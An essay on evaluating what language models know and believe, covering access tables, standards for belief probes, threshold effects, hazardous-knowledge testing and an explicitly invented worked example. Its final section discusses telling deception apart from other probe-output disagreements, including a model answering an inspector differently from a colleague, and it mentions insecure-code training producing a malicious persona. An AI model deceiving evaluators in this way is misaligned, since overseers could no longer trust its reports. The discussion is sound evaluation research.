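Finding a good $z$ for each case also does not establish global consistency, because all 16 prompts for a case concern the same unknown. In a game that Smolin and Wilder reproduce, two of the six players still under suspicion must be werewolves, so the six players' probabilities of being werewolves should add up to 200 percent. A model's answers about each player could all fit a single probability, even if the six probabilities added up to 300 percent. This would be easy to check with the Werewolf transcripts.

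### Whose beliefs are they?

Two conflicting beliefs are a contradiction only if the same entity holds both, which is why two people can disagree without contradicting themselves. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates philosophers have proposed for that entity. The most obvious is the model, the network defined by its weights. David Chalmers rejects it because the model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He prefers the "thread", a conversation that can continue even if the company running it switches to another model partway through.

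Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They agree with Chalmers that no single set of beliefs predicts everything a model does. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that objection for the most capable models, but only slightly, because all their prompts were ordinary requests. They would need to repeat the prompts while the model played different characters to find out whether the predictable beliefs belong to the weights or to its usual helpful-assistant persona.

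Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasting holds the beliefs. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and he calls the appearance of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much richer information forward. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier positions when it has read 100 tokens and processes the next. Birch could answer that a computer can delete this information and recompute it from the transcript and the weights, so the information may add nothing to the links he already recognises.

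Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidates for what holds the beliefs are the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona that the model adopts across many conversations. As evidence that personas can be stable, they cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also gave it a broadly malicious character in unrelated contexts. The table shows when two different dates for the same event would contradict each other, assuming every answer is sincere.

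| Where the two dates appear | Weights hold the beliefs | Each conversation has its own | A persona holds them across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, same persona | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate conversations, same persona | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same conversation, different personas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate conversations, different personas | Yes | No | No |

If beliefs belong to the weights, Filbry and colleagues' results show that Gemini and Gemma often contradict themselves. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the same results show that both models are mostly coherent, and the inconsistencies between conversations are just disagreements.

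But anyone can remove contradictions by dividing the believer into smaller parts. If every answer had its own believer, no model could contradict itself, and calling it consistent would mean nothing. Goldstein and Lederman therefore require that an interpretation not divide a system too finely. To justify treating conversations as separate believers, we need a reason other than the contradictions this removes, such as the flow of information that Beckmann and Butlin describe.

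This choice matters more for judgments that a model forms during a conversation than for facts it learned in training. A conversation can supply the evidence about a patient or a Werewolf player, but when a model gives Einstein's date of birth and no source in the conversation states it, the date has to come from the weights. If the model gives one date in answer to a question and another in an essay written in a separate conversation, treating the conversations as two believers removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how the same weights produced both dates.

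## How should an evaluation allow for knowledge that depends on access?

If a model gives Einstein's birth date correctly when asked but incorrectly in an essay, an evaluator can't simply record that the model knows the date or that it doesn't. Philosophers have the same problem with people, and some have worked out a way to describe what a person knows without reducing it to a single verdict.

### Access tables

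*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) begins with telephone directories. An ordinary directory lists people by name, and a reverse directory lists the same people by number. Both contain the same information, but hackers in the early 1980s prized the reverse kind because they could look up whose number they had.

Memory can also work better in one direction. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. An access table describes him by listing conditions and the information he can use under each:

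| Condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

The rows of an access table can also contradict each other. One witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness picks beardless men but helps the artist draw a bearded one. Both are confused about the beard, but an access table predicts what each will do and that description doesn't.

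An average score can hide which formats a model does well in. Suppose one model gives correct dates when answering questions but wrong ones in essays, and another does the opposite. Both score 50 percent on a test that averages the two formats, but only the second is useful for writing biographies.

In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent a state of mind as a family of probability functions, one for each condition. For a language model, the function for answering a question might give the correct date a probability of 0.95, and the function for writing an essay might give it 0.3. These probabilities preserve more of the evidence than marking each condition with a tick or a cross.

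An evaluator can fill in an access table without deciding whether the model has one store of facts, several or none, and the finished table can't show which is true. Elga and Rayo don't claim that each row corresponds to a separate part of the mind. They cite a comparison with people who order books and care only that the books arrive quickly, whether the seller takes them from a warehouse or prints them on demand. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* separates two accounts of limited access. In one, a person has several distinct states of belief, which roughly matches a model with several stores. In the other, which roughly matches a model with one store, the limits come from how the person processes representations.

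The evaluator has to decide how many rows to use. A table with a row for every prompt would only list the model's past answers, without predicting its answers to new prompts. Elga and Rayo recommend conditions that are fine enough to account for as much behaviour as possible but broad enough to describe it systematically. For example, "writing prose" should have its own row only if the model's answers in a new kind of prose resemble those in the essays already tested.

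### One fragment or every fragment

Access tables develop an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls believing that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the conflict because he drew on different fragments of his beliefs in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction, another included the railway's, and both included the belief that the street and railway were roughly parallel.

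Lewis prefers a standard on which something is true according to a person's beliefs if at least one fragment contains it, so by that standard he believed all three claims. He also accepts as legitimate a stricter standard, on which every fragment has to contain it. By that standard, he believed only that the street and the railway were parallel.

The "any" standard allows someone to believe two things without believing their combination or what follows from it. The "every" standard can imply that people don't believe things they would state without hesitation. Elga and Rayo reject "any" as a definition of belief. They would instead count a divided person as believing something if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. That seems sensible for everyday talk about beliefs, but an evaluation needs a specific threshold for "enough".

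### When does a reading of hidden states count as a belief?

A table for a language model can include a row for a probe, but the probe may detect something quite unlike a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Why it isn't enough alone |
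|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct readings on facts the model should have learned | Most true statements in a dataset are also easy to verify online, and the probe may read that instead |
| Coherence | Matching readings for rewordings and logically related statements | "Most Westerners believe this" can also give coherent readings |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for different subjects | A property other than truth could be just as uniform |
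| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | What the model does with a belief also depends on its aims |

Their earlier probes failed on negated sentences even after some training on other negations, which shows why accuracy isn't enough. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent representation shouldn't count both answers as true.

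Uniformity is close to an "every" standard. A model with one accurate representation for cities and another for arithmetic would fail this condition, even if each worked perfectly in its own area. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would track the truth piecemeal, but say that it wouldn't have a single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a reading that works across subjects is more useful to researchers. An access table only needs to record where each reading works.

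In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes to test all four conditions. They report high accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and reliable changes in behaviour when they steered the models along the probes' directions. Training the probes on diverse data produced directions that worked across domains, which they count as uniformity. But such a direction could combine several narrower signals, as could the joint probes that Ying and colleagues trained.

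Confidence scores need similar conditions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tests whether the scores have structural coherence, faithfulness and usefulness, and finds that widely used methods violate these conditions while appearing well calibrated. A method that gave every claim 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated on a test where half the claims were true, but it would also give each of three candidates for a single job a 50 percent chance of getting it, which adds up to 150 percent.

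### How the standard sets the result

Suppose a model stores a fact in one place, and each of five access methods detects it 90 percent of the time. If the methods' errors are independent, all five detect the fact only 59 percent of the time ($0.9^5$). If each method also has a 5 percent chance of falsely detecting a fact the model lacks, at least one of the five does so 23 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$).

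| Standard | Stored facts that pass | Missing facts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five methods | over 99.9% | 23% |
| At least three of the five | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Every method | 59% | under 0.001% |

In this example, about 41 percent of stored facts would show up under some methods and not others, so noise alone would make the model's knowledge look divided. Real methods often fail on the same difficult facts, which makes the figures less extreme. The majority standard makes few mistakes of either kind, but only because all five methods reach the same store. If a model had one date for answers and another for essays, a majority vote would hide the difference.

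*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses both standards in its knowledge profiles, with "any" for its two encoding questions and "every" for its four knowledge questions. The researchers chose different standards because one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while robust recall shouldn't depend on a question's phrasing or direction.

But suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering any of the six questions correctly on each attempt. It gets eight attempts at each question and passes if it gets more than half right, so it passes any one question 59 percent of the time. It then passes at least one of the two encoding questions 84 percent of the time and all four knowledge questions only 12 percent of the time. About 73 percent of such facts would count as encoded but not known, even though all six questions were equally hard for the model.

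This affects only facts near the threshold. If the chance of a correct answer is 90 percent, the model passes all four knowledge questions about 98 percent of the time. The researchers report that their findings also hold with other thresholds, but every threshold has its own borderline facts, so it would help to know how many there are.

The rule for combining repeated answers also affects what counts as known. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) samples ten answers and counts a fact as known if the correct answer is the most frequent. A fact with four correct answers and six different wrong ones would pass, though it would fail a majority rule. When Sok and colleagues checked whether reasoning could recover an answer, they required at least one success in sixteen attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would meet that criterion 56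 percent of the time.

The task can change the count even more. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) identified 110 samples of one kind of knowledge by having a model answer questions, and 436 with an inference task, which it describes as a simpler use of knowledge. The two methods found comparable amounts on the samples that both covered.

### Which standard suits which purpose?

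People who want to misuse a model can choose how to extract its knowledge, so a test for hazardous knowledge should count success by any method available to them. If they can reach the model only through a company's website, they can use any kind of prompt. If they can download the weights, they can also use steering and further training.

Lewis's fragments suggest a further risk. A model may never combine two steps of a dangerous procedure, but a person could get one from a direct answer and the other from a translation, then put them together. Evaluators should pool what they find through every access method before judging whether the model can supply the whole procedure.

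The "any" standard also suits checks on whether developers have removed a fact. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), which studies editing and unlearning, uses multiple-choice questions at three levels of generality. For the structure of DNA, these range from its place in molecular biology to who discovered the double helix in 1953. Some questions are reversed, some compare candidates, and some approach the fact through related facts. This is much better than repeating the original question, but every test is a prompt, and a model could fail them all and still recover the fact after brief retraining. Each additional test also brings more false alarms, which evaluators can estimate by testing a model that never learned the fact.

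An evaluation of reliability should pass a fact only if the model gets it right through every access method relevant to the intended use. A medical reference tool that gives the right dose in English and the wrong one in Spanish isn't reliable for a hospital that uses both languages, but its answers in Korean may not matter there. Since adding access methods lowers the share of facts that pass, evaluators should also report the results for each method separately.

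A developer deciding whether to deploy a model for a particular job should test its knowledge in the way the job will use it. If the job is writing code for a smart oven, one of the tasks that Slocum and colleagues used, the developer should check the temperature in the code. A correct answer to "How hot should the oven be?" is only indirect evidence that the code will set the right temperature.

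### Evaluations that compare several methods

*MedProb* (2026) compares three access methods on medical questions, using models that take both images and text. On average across nine combinations of model and dataset, free-text answers were right 59.8 percent of the time. Choosing the option with the highest probability, which avoids refusals and badly formatted answers, raised this to 64.4 percent, and probes reached 78.6 percent. *MedProb* attributes the 14.2-point gap between the last two methods to probes' richer access to the models' internal representations, but some of it may come from the labelled examples used to train the probes.

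Averages also don't show whether the methods succeed on the same questions. The 18.8-point gap between probes and free-text answers could mean that only the probe was right on 18.8 percent of questions and only the free-text answer was right on none. Those figures could also be 30 percent and 11.2 percent, which would be much better evidence that the two methods draw on different information. *MedProb* used a paired significance test based on these disagreements, so reporting the two counts would take little extra work.

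*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports how often a probe and a model choose the same option, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This agreement needs the same correction for chance as the agreement between short and long answers. The study also counts a model as having the knowledge whenever the probe is right, even when it is right by chance. Suppose a probe scores 70 percent on questions with four options and picks at random whenever it can't detect the answer. It then detected the answer to 60 percent of the questions and got another 10 percent right by chance.

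A comparison between methods can also fail because the methods can use different clues. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested whether Llama 3 models could find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's sermons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a probe on the 1B model scored 0.93, while prompting the 1B and 8B models scored 0.17 to 0.18. This gap may not reflect hidden knowledge, because parallel phrases usually occur close together and a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98.

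The probe may have been able to read each phrase's rough position from the hidden states, but the researchers shuffled the phrases in the prompts to remove that clue. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the shuffled prompts, so a model can do the task without position information. Because the probe may still have used that information, this experiment doesn't show that Llama recognises parallel structure but fails to report it.

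### A procedure

An evaluation that covers several methods could go as follows:

1. **Choose the purpose and the standard before testing.** Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever standard gives the more striking result.
2. **Test the same facts with every method.** Include some facts that the model can't know, such as the birth dates of invented people, to measure false positives.
3. **Repeat each test without changing it.** Two methods differ only if their results vary more than repeated runs of one method do.
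4. **Give each method its own control.** The next table suggests some.
5. **Run the prompts with thinking off and on.** Elga and Rayo count information as accessible only if someone can use it immediately. Most people know that "dreamt" is an English word, but they need time to think of it when asked for a word ending in "mt". Thinking should have its own row for the same reason.
6. **Record the answers themselves, including the wrong ones.** Scores alone can't show whether two methods share an error.
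7. **Keep one method back.** Use the others to predict its results, and then run it.

| Method | What might look like knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A guess based on the question or a hint | Questions about invented people, and wrong hints of the same type |
| Free generation | A plausible guess, or a grading error | Essays about invented people, and a sample graded by hand |
| Probe | Patterns in the labels, wording or position | Shuffled labels, and classifiers that see only words or positions |
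| Parameter inspection | Components that any similar question needs | Components for other facts, and for two wordings of one question |
| Editing | Effects of changing the weights at all | The same kind of edit to an unrelated fact |

Sok and colleagues' controls show that the correct first token didn't help Llama 3.1 simply by starting its reply. A plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy, and a generic opening to the answer made no difference.

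Smolin and Wilder offer a good example of the last step. They predicted a model's decisions in new framings, and they also fitted their formula on two of their domains and tested it on the third. Its predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models. Researchers could use the same design but hold out an access method, such as an essay or a probe, instead of a domain.

### A worked example

The bridges, years and results in the table below are invented. An evaluator tests whether a model knows when five bridges opened. Each cell gives the most common year in ten runs and how often it came up. The probe's ten runs are ten probes trained on different examples, each choosing from the same five years.

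| Bridge (correct year) | Question | Question with thinking | Essay | Question in Spanish | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1931) | 1931 (10) | 1931 (10) | 1931 (9) | 1931 (10) | 1931 (10) |
| B (1884) | 1887 (9) | 1887 (10) | 1887 (8) | 1887 (9) | 1887 (9) |
| C (1902) | 1902 (6) | 1902 (9) | 1902 (5) | 1902 (6) | 1902 (8) |
| D (1957) | 1957 (10) | 1957 (10) | 1975 (9) | 1957 (9) | 1957 (9) |
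| E (1869) | No year more than twice | No year more than twice | No year more than twice | No year more than twice | 1869 (8) |

Suppose a method passes if it gives the correct year in more than half of its runs. The model then knows four of the five dates by the "any" standard and one by the "every" standard. It knows three if the evaluator counts only direct questions answered without thinking, and one if the evaluator counts only essays.

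The model fails on Bridge B by every standard, but this row is the best evidence in the table that the methods share a source. All the methods give the same wrong year, 1887, which is unlikely to happen by chance unless that year is a common mistake in books.

For Bridge C, the model passes in the question format with six correct answers and fails in the essay format with five. That difference is too small to show that the format matters. If the chance of a correct answer were 60 percent in both formats, the model would still get five or fewer right in the essay format more than a third of the time.

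Bridge D is different. Suppose the tenth essay gave 1957. If questions and essays had the same chance of producing that year, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 8,000 tries. The evaluator still needs to find the cause. For instance, the essays may mention another bridge that opened in 1975, and the model may be confusing the two.

If the model has one date for answering questions and another for writing prose, it should give 1957 in a quiz and 1975 in a magazine article. The evaluator can record this prediction before testing both. If the article gives 1957, "writing prose" was too broad a condition, and the table needs a narrower one.

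Only the probe gets Bridge E right. A probe that found nothing would still choose the correct year a fifth of the time, and probes trained on similar examples might well make the same lucky choice, so one such row is very weak evidence. If every other method failed on 100 bridges, luck could explain a probe that was right about 22 of them, but not one that was right about 60.

### What closed weights prevent

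Outsiders who can only prompt a closed model could fill in every column of the invented table except the last, but without the probe, Bridge E would look like a fact the model lacks. When outsiders test for hazardous knowledge, they can report that none of their prompts produced it, which is weaker than showing that the model doesn't have it. They also can't check whether retraining brings back a removed fact unless the company lets customers train the model further.

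Small open models aren't good substitutes for models like GPT-5.2. On the sermon task, the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.17 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.90, so we would learn little about GPT-5.2 by studying Llama.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone, and recommend looking inside it. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour may reveal more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least in the most capable models. But Smolin and Wilder's method can find only beliefs that affect the answers it collects, and a search for concealed knowledge also has to look for beliefs that don't affect those answers.

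### Does a disagreement show deception?

When a probe classifies a statement as true and the model calls it false, the model is not necessarily lying. In *MedProb*, the probes were right and the free-text answers wrong on at least 18.8 percent of the questions, on average. Treating those disagreements as lies could be badly misleading, because it seems unlikely that the models lied about nearly a fifth of the questions.

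A model's output can disagree with a probe for many reasons other than deception. The model may fail to start the right answer, as in many of the errors that Sok and colleagues studied, or it may recognise an answer only once it appears in the text. The probe may also be wrong. Even the disagreements that Liu and colleagues labelled "deception" don't imply that the model intended to deceive.

Lies may also be rare compared with these other causes. Suppose a model lies on 5 of 1,000 questions and a probe catches all five. If the other causes produce a disagreement on 10 percent of the remaining questions, the probe will flag about 105 answers, and fewer than 5 percent of them will be lies.

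To show that a model is deceptive, even an evaluator who could read its beliefs perfectly would also need evidence that it gives the wrong answer for a purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a system whether it aims to inform people or to deceive them, so its output depends on more than what it believes.

An evaluator can look for this by keeping the question the same and changing only who is asking or what depends on the answer. If the model can't recall a fact, it should usually fail whoever asks. If it repeatedly gives the right answer to a colleague and the same wrong answer to an inspector, poor recall is not a good explanation. The evaluator would still have to rule out that the prompt had led the model to play a role.
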